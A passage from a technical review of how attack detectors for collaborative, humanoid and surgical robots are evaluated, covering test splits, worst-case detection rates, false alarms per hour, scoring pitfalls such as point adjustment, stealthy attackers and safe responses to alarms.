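| **Proximity** | Distances read 0.30 m too long | Scans recorded with nobody nearby | Distance error grows by 1 cm per second |
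| **Force** | Force reads 30 N too low | Readings from a cycle without contact | Force error grows by 1 N per second |

The testers would run six rounds, leaving out each sensor once and each pattern once. In the force round, the designers could use the six position and proximity attacks to choose features, settings and the final model, but no force attacks. They would then reset the threshold on normal runs to give the same false-alarm rate as in every other round, and count how many attacks in the three force cells raised an alarm. In the replay round, they would develop the detector on offsets and drifts and test it on the three replays.

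Each cell would get two results, which could differ. A detector might recognise force replays after training on position replays but miss them after training only on other kinds of force attack. A stricter version would exclude both types of related attack from training. To test force replay, the designers would have to exclude every force attack and every replay, leaving only four cells for training.

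If the designers use no attacks to make any choice, these rounds all produce the same detector, so one round is enough. But they would have to fix the features, settings and threshold before seeing any attack results. If they tried a second model after seeing which cells the first one missed, they would be using the test data for tuning.

The testers should also put each recorded run entirely in training or entirely in testing. Detectors often work on short windows of data. At ten readings a second, two three-second windows that start 0.1 s apart share 29 of 30 readings. If the testers shuffled the windows before splitting them, near-copies of the test data would end up in training, as *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) warns. The same paper notes that a classifier may learn to recognise a recording session instead of an attack. Alternating normal and attacked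 runs on the same day, with the same workpieces, would make that less likely.

Testers should carry out the attacks while the robot is running, with a padded dummy in place of a person. Editing old recordings is cheaper, but it can't show how the arm would respond to the false readings. In a real position attack, that response would change the later readings.

These rounds cover only new types of attack. To test new strengths, the testers could develop the detector on a 30 N force error and then try 10 N. They could also repeat the test with a heavier workpiece or another model of arm. To test the detector against an attacker who adapts, they could give the attacker a copy of it and let them adjust each attack until the alarms stopped. This would measure the largest error the attacker could introduce without an alarm, which is more useful here than a detection rate.

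### Why the worst cell matters

Suppose a detector catches every attack in eight cells and none in the ninth, force replay. Its average is 89%, the same as for a detector that catches 89% in every cell. But an attacker who knew about the gap would use force replay and evade the first detector every time, while the second would catch most attempts.

Something close to this happened in Blakely's experiment. In the simulated process, the best classical detector for each disturbance detected 100% of samples for six of the seven disturbances and 0% for replay, an average of 86%. In the real process, the best classical detectors averaged 78% over nine disturbances and again detected 0% of replay samples. None of the neural or other detectors in the comparison did better against replay.

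The reason is probably the same as for the replayed scan that every version of Rivera and colleagues' detector missed. Both processes ran almost entirely in a steady state, so old readings looked much like current ones. A cobot's detector could miss force readings replayed from a cycle without contact for the same reason.

Separate results for each cell also show which detectors would work well together, whereas a designer who looked only at averages might keep two that miss the same attacks. One of Blakely's detectors measured how fast readings changed. It did no better than chance against a constant offset in the real process, because adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences between them unchanged. Other detectors compared the readings' actual levels and caught the offset.

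*Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers*, a 2020 paper on fooling biometric sensors, makes a general argument for judging a detector by its worst result, because it assumes that an attacker will pick whichever attack the system detects least often. It suggests leaving each known attack type out of training in turn and using the lowest detection rate as a rough estimate for unknown types. The estimate can still be too high, since a future attack may be harder to detect than any in the test.

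The lowest detection rate in the table doesn't always belong to the most dangerous attack. Missing a 1 mm position error may matter less than missing one in ten attacks that hide a person. Some attacks are also harder to carry out. Replaying a scan requires access to the data link, while using a magnet requires only a moment near the workpiece. Evaluations should therefore report the full table alongside the lowest rate, with the size of the error each attack causes and the access it requires.

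A test that reports detection rates by attack type also needs enough attacks of each type. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset on water quality, contains 14 attack segments, including seven replays, three drifts and only one plain offset. If each segment counts as one attack, a detector's detection rate for plain offsets can only be 0% or 100%.

With few runs, the lowest of nine rates will often look bad by chance. If a detector truly caught 90% of attacks in every cell and each cell had 20 independent runs, there would be a 72% chance that at least one cell showed a measured rate of 80% or less. With 100 runs per cell, that chance would fall to about 2%, but the testers would need 900 attacked runs each time they filled the table.

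## What the reported detection and false-alarm rates mean

A detector on a working robot spends nearly all its time on normal data, so even a very low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Their number depends on how often the detector makes a decision. Rivera and colleagues' scanner detector makes six decisions a second, while Gualandi and Papadopoulos's joint-position detector makes more than 300.

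### From a percentage to alarms per hour

Rivera and colleagues' detector raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is more than three standard deviations from its mean. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, 0.27% of normal scans would trigger an alarm. At six scans a second, or 21,600 an hour, that would be about 58 false alarms an hour, almost one a minute.

The real number of false alarms could be quite different. The error is a sum of squares, and such sums often have a long upper tail, which would produce more alarms. Whatever the distribution, at most a ninth of the scans used to calculate the mean and standard deviation can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, but that limit would still allow 2,400 alarms an hour. Rivera and colleagues did not publish a false-alarm count that would narrow this range.

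Alarms also come in bursts. Each score covers the latest 100 scans, 99 of which were also in the previous score, so one odd moment can keep the score high for a while. The 58 alarmed scans might be 58 separate interruptions or six bursts of about ten. The worker who has to restart the robot cares about the number of bursts, so a test report should state how far apart two alarms must be to count separately.

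The joint-position detector takes a sample every 3 ms, so a false-alarm probability of one in a million means one alarmed sample every 3,000 s (50 minutes) on average, or about ten in an eight-hour shift. Gualandi and Papadopoulos give the interval as 0.95 years, which is 10,000 times too long, but elsewhere in the same paper they correctly convert the same probability to 0.83 hours. This detector's windows also overlap, so alarmed samples may come in bursts. If each burst contained five, there would be a burst roughly every four hours.

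Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) do this conversion for a surgical robot in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*. Their monitor scores windows of 227 ms, so it makes about 15,850 decisions in an hour of surgery. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about 16 false alarms an hour. In their test data, neighbouring windows share 25 of 30 frames. A monitor that scored every such window would make six times as many decisions and, at the same rate, falsely flag about 95 windows an hour.

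### Good separation with no usable threshold

The area under the ROC curve, which many of the robot-arm studies report, can be high even when a detector has this problem. Suppose every attacked window scores 5, 99% of normal windows score less than 5, and the other 1% score more. The area is 0.99, which looks excellent. But at 15,850 decisions an hour, any threshold low enough to catch the attacks also raises at least 158 false alarms an hour. If the hospital will accept only one an hour, the threshold has to be above 5, and the detector misses every attack.

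Zhang, Afroze and colleagues found a similar reversal in their own results. The attack pattern that their detector separated best from normal data, measured by the area under the curve, could be undetectable at any size once they limited the number of alarms. They therefore report the smallest tool movement that the monitor can detect at an alarm rate acceptable in surgery, and compare it with a clinical tolerance of 1 mm. A surgeon can judge that figure more easily than a detection rate, because it shows how far an undetected attack could move the tool.

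The size of error the detector could catch depended heavily on how the attacker spread it over time. The detector could pick out a sudden step of 0.019° in a joint reading, but a steady ramp had to reach 0.174° within one window. Any ramp slower than about 0.77° per second stays below that limit, and could add up to nearly 8° in ten seconds. A second check compares the joint with two other motors about once an hour. It may catch gradual drift, but it is far too slow to protect someone standing beside an arm. The researchers tested on recordings from a real robot and added the attacks afterwards.

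### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a cobot works 2,000 hours a year, or 120,000 minutes, and its detector makes one decision a minute. Suppose also that the cobot is under attack for ten of those minutes, and that the detector catches 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest.

| | Minutes in a year | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 10 | about 10 |
| Normal | 119,990 | about 120 |

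Only about 8% of the alarms are caused by attacks. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be caused by attacks, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in every 12,000 minutes without an attack.

If half the minutes in a laboratory test contained attacks, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its error rates would be the same as in the factory, but attacks would be more common. A published share of correct alarms from a test recording therefore can't be assumed to hold in a factory.

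Ten attacked minutes a year is probably an overestimate, since most cobots may never be attacked. In a year without an attack, every alarm is false. The detector can still be useful, because 120 alarms in 2,000 hours is about one every two shifts, which is few enough for someone to investigate each one. But that person will nearly always find nothing, and may come to expect false alarms.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, recommend reporting the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage. Operators can easily understand "one false alarm every hour". Researchers can also use this time to fairly compare detectors that make decisions at different intervals, including those that sometimes wait for more data.

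### How far a person walks before the alarm

Detection delays are easier to judge when converted to distances. Rivera and colleagues report an average delay of 20 scans, or 3.3 s. The separation formula assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, at which a person covers 5.3 m in that time, more than the width of many robot cells.

The average delay also leaves out missed attacks, so a detector that misses the hardest attacks can appear faster than one that catches them late. Half of the 59 detections came within 15 scans. Counting the 21 misses as slower than any detection raises the median delay over all 80 runs to between 20 and 25 scans, which is about 3.7 s, or 6 m of walking.

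The available time is usually much shorter. Before Bajrami and colleagues trimmed the cell by 0.31 m, that distance could have allowed for some delay. A person and a robot approaching each other at 2.6 m/s cover it in 0.12 s. A scanner that delivers six scans a second takes 0.17 s for each one, so even a detector that raised the alarm on the first false scan could be too late.

Such a detector could still limit a long attack or keep the robot from restarting under false data. But relying on it to prevent a collision would add about 5 m to the protective distance, which would defeat the purpose of working without a fence.

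### What twenty clean trials can show

In *PhantomTac*, the arm and the humanoid each completed all 20 of their trials without a magnetic tag. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both controllers are reliable in normal operation. But if a controller failed in 14% of trials, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 20 without a failure. Twenty clean trials therefore leave a failure rate of up to 14% open at 95% confidence. The general formula for $n$ trials without a failure is

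$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is larger than about 20. Bringing the limit down to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. For a rate per hour, the corresponding limit is three divided by the hours of normal work without an alarm. A maker who wants to show that false alarms come less than once in 1,000 hours would need 3,000 hours without one.

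Few robot studies come close to that. Janus, the monitor inside the controller, raised no false alarms in 40 s of simulated normal movement, which is compatible with as many as 270 an hour. The true rate could be even higher, because Longari and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same 40 s.

Detection rates are also uncertain when they come from only a few attacks. Rivera and colleagues' largest detector caught 18 of 20 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%. That range assumes the 20 attacks were independent, but they were ten types used twice each. Avanzi and colleagues' averaged score detected all four cycles with a 5 mm shift on the real arm, but the true rate could be as low as 47%.

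More trials reduce only the sampling error. If all 3,000 hours came from one arm repeating one task, they would provide little evidence of what happens when a worker hands the arm a heavier part.

### Credit for a whole attack from one alarm

Many studies of anomaly detection in recorded data use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector flags any sample during an anomaly, the rule counts every sample of that anomaly as detected. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough for an operator to look at the data and find the rest.

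Suppose a recording has 1,000 samples, and one attack covers 100 of them. A detector that ignores the data and flags 2% of samples at random will typically flag 18 normal samples and 2 attacked ones.

| | Without point adjustment | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked samples counted as detected | 2 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Share of alarms counted as correct | 2 of 20 (10%) | 100 of 118 (85%) |
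| F1 score | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Flagging samples at random at this rate has an 87% chance of flagging at least one sample in a 100-sample attack, but only an 18% chance in a 10-sample attack. The rule therefore makes longer attacks easier to count as detected.

Point adjustment has had a large effect on published scores. Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021), assigned random anomaly scores to data from a water-treatment test plant. The F1 score was 0.216 without point adjustment and 0.969 with it. On four of five datasets, the random scores beat all seven published methods in the comparison. Point adjustment also helps real detectors. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises the F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the alarms.

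Rivera and colleagues counted an attack as caught at its first alarm, a method with a milder form of the same weakness. If 0.27% of scans raise an alarm by chance, the probability of at least one such alarm within 90 scans is 22%. The only detector that caught the slow drift did so after 85 scans in one building and 90 in the other. Chance is not the most likely explanation, because the delays were so similar, but it is hard to rule out without a false-alarm rate.

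### What evaluators propose instead

Kim and colleagues suggested giving credit for a whole anomaly only if the detector flags at least a chosen percentage of the samples in it. Random scores look much worse under this rule. The rule suits robots less well, because a detector that stops the arm on the first false reading has succeeded even if it flags few samples afterwards.

A variant described in *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) fits better, since it counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within the anomaly's first $k$ steps. For a robot, engineers could derive $k$ from the stopping distance. If the robot cell can tolerate a delay of 0.2 s and the sensor delivers ten readings a second, $k$ is 2, and an attack that first triggers an alarm on the third reading counts as missed.

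More recent proposals try to remove the reward for luck. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adapts a correction from the study of clustering:

$$\mathrm{Adj}(V) = \frac{V - \mathbb{E}[V_{\mathrm{rand}}]}{V_{\max} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\mathrm{rand}}]}$$

Here $V$ is the detector's score, $\mathbb{E}[V_{\mathrm{rand}}]$ is the average score of a random detector, and $V_{\max}$ is the best possible score. If a random detector scores 0.60 on average and the maximum is 1, a detector that scores 0.70 gets an adjusted score of 0.25.

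*DQE* (2026) scores captured anomalies, near misses and false alarms separately. A detector that does not respond to an anomaly gets no credit for avoiding false alarms around it. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) groups existing measures by the problem each one addresses, and one group covers resistance to random scores. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* sets out properties that a sound measure should provably have.

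In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) independently tested whether random detectors can still score well on the replacement measures. Lyu ran random detectors on 250 recordings, each with one anomaly, and counted how often they reached 90% of the best real detector's score. With a single random run, they did so on at most 11% of recordings under any replacement measure.

When Lyu instead kept only the best of 41 random runs, random scores reached that level on 98% of recordings under one popular measure, which gives credit for alarms close in time to an anomaly, and on 60% under the area under the ROC curve. They did so on at most 8% under measures based on the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of anomalous samples detected. When anomalies are rare, random alarms are nearly always wrong, so keeping the best of many runs raises these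 scores little.

Many researchers train a network several times and could report only the best run. In Zaro's test, reporting only the transformer's best run would have raised its reported detection rate for unseen botnet traffic from 17.6% to 88.2%. Lyu recommends publishing single-run scores or stating how many runs there were.

For a robot that works near people, two figures would probably be more useful than any combined score: the share of attacks that raise an alarm within the delay the robot's work cell can tolerate, and the number of separate false alarms per hour. Neither figure would help with an attacker who never triggers an alarm.

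### Measuring the harm from attacks that never raise an alarm

Urbina and colleagues falsified the acidity readings and pump messages in a water-treatment test plant, and a detector that accumulated small errors over time caught every attack. They then considered a stealthy attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold. The detection rate against such an attacker is 0% at every setting, so an ROC curve can't show which detector is better.

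The same difficulty arises with robot joint data. Shen and colleagues forged readings that stayed within the learned limits for position, speed and effort and reproduced the way linked joints shake together. Two of their four checks looked for violations of those patterns and were easy to bypass. The best check relied on the fine timing of real hardware and flagged 13% of attacks. That figure depends as much on the quality of the forgery as on the check, and all four checks would have scored better against cruder forgeries.

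Urbina and colleagues measure how far an attacker can push an important quantity, such as acidity, per unit of time without being detected. They plot this against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less harm.

In the test plant, a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to reach that level when the detector used the best of three models, and less than three minutes when it used either of the others. The damage was still possible with all three models, but two more minutes could be enough for an operator to notice some other sign of trouble.

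They also falsified the water level in a tank, where an error of 0.3 m was enough to cause an overflow. A test that judged each reading separately prevented the overflow only when its threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative test prevented it with an average of about 170 minutes between false alarms. That average is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so the true value could be anywhere from about one hour to 13 hours.

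The measure takes extra work to use, because someone has to design the worst undetected attack for each detector. Urbina and colleagues warn that no single test set-up is ideal for measuring both the effects of attacks and the rate of false alarms. Researchers can run dangerous attacks in simulations, but the false-alarm rates there are unrealistic. Data from working plants give realistic false-alarm rates but don't let researchers test attacks.

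### The joint-position attack on this scale

Gualandi and Papadopoulos's results fit this scheme well because their attacker was designed to stay undetected. The largest deviation over the 6 s of the attack is calculated as follows.

| | Largest deviation per second | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.60 m | None |
| Passive detector | 0.61 m | One alarmed sample per 50 minutes, by calculation |
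| Active defence | 0.25 m | Command reduced by more than 0.1% once per 50 minutes, by calculation |

Against this attack, the passive detector adds false alarms but no protection. It might have helped with a faster or more distant target, because the attacker was aiming for a fixed point about 3.57 m away and could reach it slowly enough to stay hidden.

The active defence clearly limits harm better than the detector, but their false alarms are not comparable. A false alarm from the active defence can be a 0.1% reduction in a command for 3 ms, which a worker would never notice. Under the same noise model, a 20% reduction would occur about once in 170,000 years, though that figure mostly reflects how much the calculation differs from a real arm.

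The chi-squared distribution also shows how other thresholds would affect the passive detector. The last column gives the largest residual an attacker could sustain at each threshold, compared with the published setting.

| Average time between alarmed samples | Threshold | Attacker's residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | about 680 | 94% |
| 30 s | about 740 | 97% |
| 50 minutes | about 780 | 100% |
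| 0.95 years | about 850 | 104% |

Raising the threshold to get the 0.95 years between false alarms that Gualandi and Papadopoulos intended would give the attacker only 4% more room. Lowering it until three samples a second raised alarms would reduce the attacker's room by only 6%. So there is little reason to tolerate frequent false alarms from this detector, and adjusting its threshold will not solve the problem of stealthy attacks.

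These figures assume that the bell curve holds very far from the average. Real encoders occasionally glitch, which would cause more false alarms than the table predicts, especially in the last row. The residual is also only a stand-in for harm. A full comparison would repeat the simulated attack at each threshold.

### What a false alarm costs beside a person

When an alarm stops the robot, someone has to check the cell and restart it. If that takes 30 s, 58 separate false alarms an hour would stop the robot for 29 minutes, about half the working time. One false alarm every 50 minutes would stop it for about 1% of the time. A factory would be unlikely to keep using the first detector, even if it detected every attack.

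Designers already have to choose between missed approaches and needless detections when they place ordinary proximity sensors. Piamba, Rengifo and Guzmán (2025), in *False positives and negatives in human-robot collision prevention*, used virtual reality to test arrangements of ultrasonic and infrared sensors on a small cobot. Sensors at the end joint missed the fewest approaches, while sensors along the sides of the arm caused the fewest needless detections. An attack detector would add its own false stops to those the safety sensors cause.

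Frequent false stops put pressure on staff to raise the threshold, silence the alarm or switch off the detector. An attacker could exploit this by spending a week triggering harmless-looking alarms, then starting the real attack once staff have relaxed the detector. Requiring a second person to approve threshold changes, and keeping a record of them, would make this harder.

An attacker who only wants to halt production, which the magnetic tags could do, doesn't need to avoid detection. A detector that stops the robot whenever two sensors disagree makes this attack easier, since the attacker only has to disturb one of them. This drawback is usually acceptable when the robot works next to a person, but the maker should still account for it.

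A graded response could reduce the working time lost to false alarms. The robot would slow down at a low threshold and stop at a higher one. Slowing loses less working time than stopping, so the threshold for slowing could be more sensitive. Slowing also shortens the distance the robot needs to stop if the alarm turns out to be real.

### When stopping is itself unsafe

When the arm is in free space, stopping it with the brakes is a good default. Braking needs no sensor readings, so it works even when the detector can't identify which sensor is giving false readings. But if the arm is already pressing someone's hand against a fixture, locked brakes keep the hand trapped, so the robot should release the pressure by opening the gripper, backing away or letting the person push the arm aside.

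To back away, the robot needs to know which direction to move, so if its joint readings are suspect, the arm could press harder instead. It may be safer to let the joints move freely while the motors support only the arm's own weight, but calculating the motor force needed also requires the joint angles. Small errors in those angles would make the arm drift slowly, and large ones could make it drop or rise.

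The safe response to an alarm also depends on what the robot is holding or doing. A gripper that opens on every alarm could drop a heavy part on someone's foot. A sudden stop can spill hot liquid or swing a hanging load, and a walking humanoid that switches off its leg motors falls over. A surgical robot that freezes with an instrument inside a patient is not in a safe state either, and someone has to take over.

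Gualandi and Papadopoulos's defence keeps supporting the arm's weight, so the arm shouldn't drop, but it may coast. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang and colleagues suggest a cautious recovery routine for a gripper whose force reading looks too low. They don't specify the details, which would have to depend on whether the gripper is holding a cardboard box or a person's fingers.

Designers need to choose how the robot responds to an alarm at each stage of a task, and test that response along with the detector. A study that tests only the detector doesn't show whether an alarm would have protected anyone.

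### What each case reported

The cases in the table can't be ranked against each other because their tests measured different things. The last column lists the information still needed to judge how well a detector protects against spoofing near people.

| Case | Detection | False alarms | Delay | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor check for touch readings, Zhang and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Any test of the defence |
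| Scanner autoencoder, Rivera and colleagues | 59 of 80 runs; best version 18 of 20 | Not reported | 0 to 15 s | False-alarm rate; real robot; clear unit for the 99% |
| Joint-position detector, Gualandi and Papadopoulos | No alarm in the one simulated attack | One sample in a million, by calculation | No alarm | Run without an attack; real arm |
| Camera check, *ViSTR-GP* | More frequent alarms than three simpler detectors | Target of 0.5% of frames | Bars on a chart | Replay during unaltered movement; changing tasks |
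| Protected monitor, Longari and colleagues | 50 of 56 simulated attacks | None in 40 s | 0.01 to 9.38 s | False readings from the encoder itself; attacks on a real arm |
| Factory faults, Grambow and colleagues | Area under the curve from 0.16 to 1.00 | Some when the starting pose changed | 0 to 182 ms, with thresholds tuned to each fault | Attacks |
| Sabotaged arm, Avanzi and colleagues | 17% to 91% of samples on the real arm | 0% to 5.7% of samples | 0.75 s for a wrong path; 580 s for a slow speed-up | False sensor readings; people |
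| Surgical robot, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues | Smallest detectable step 0.019° | Limit set for surgery | Decision every 227 ms | Attacks on the running robot |
| Left-out network attacks, Zaro | 4.6% to 76.2% of flows on average | Set at 1% of normal flows | Not applicable to robot motion | Robots and sensor data |
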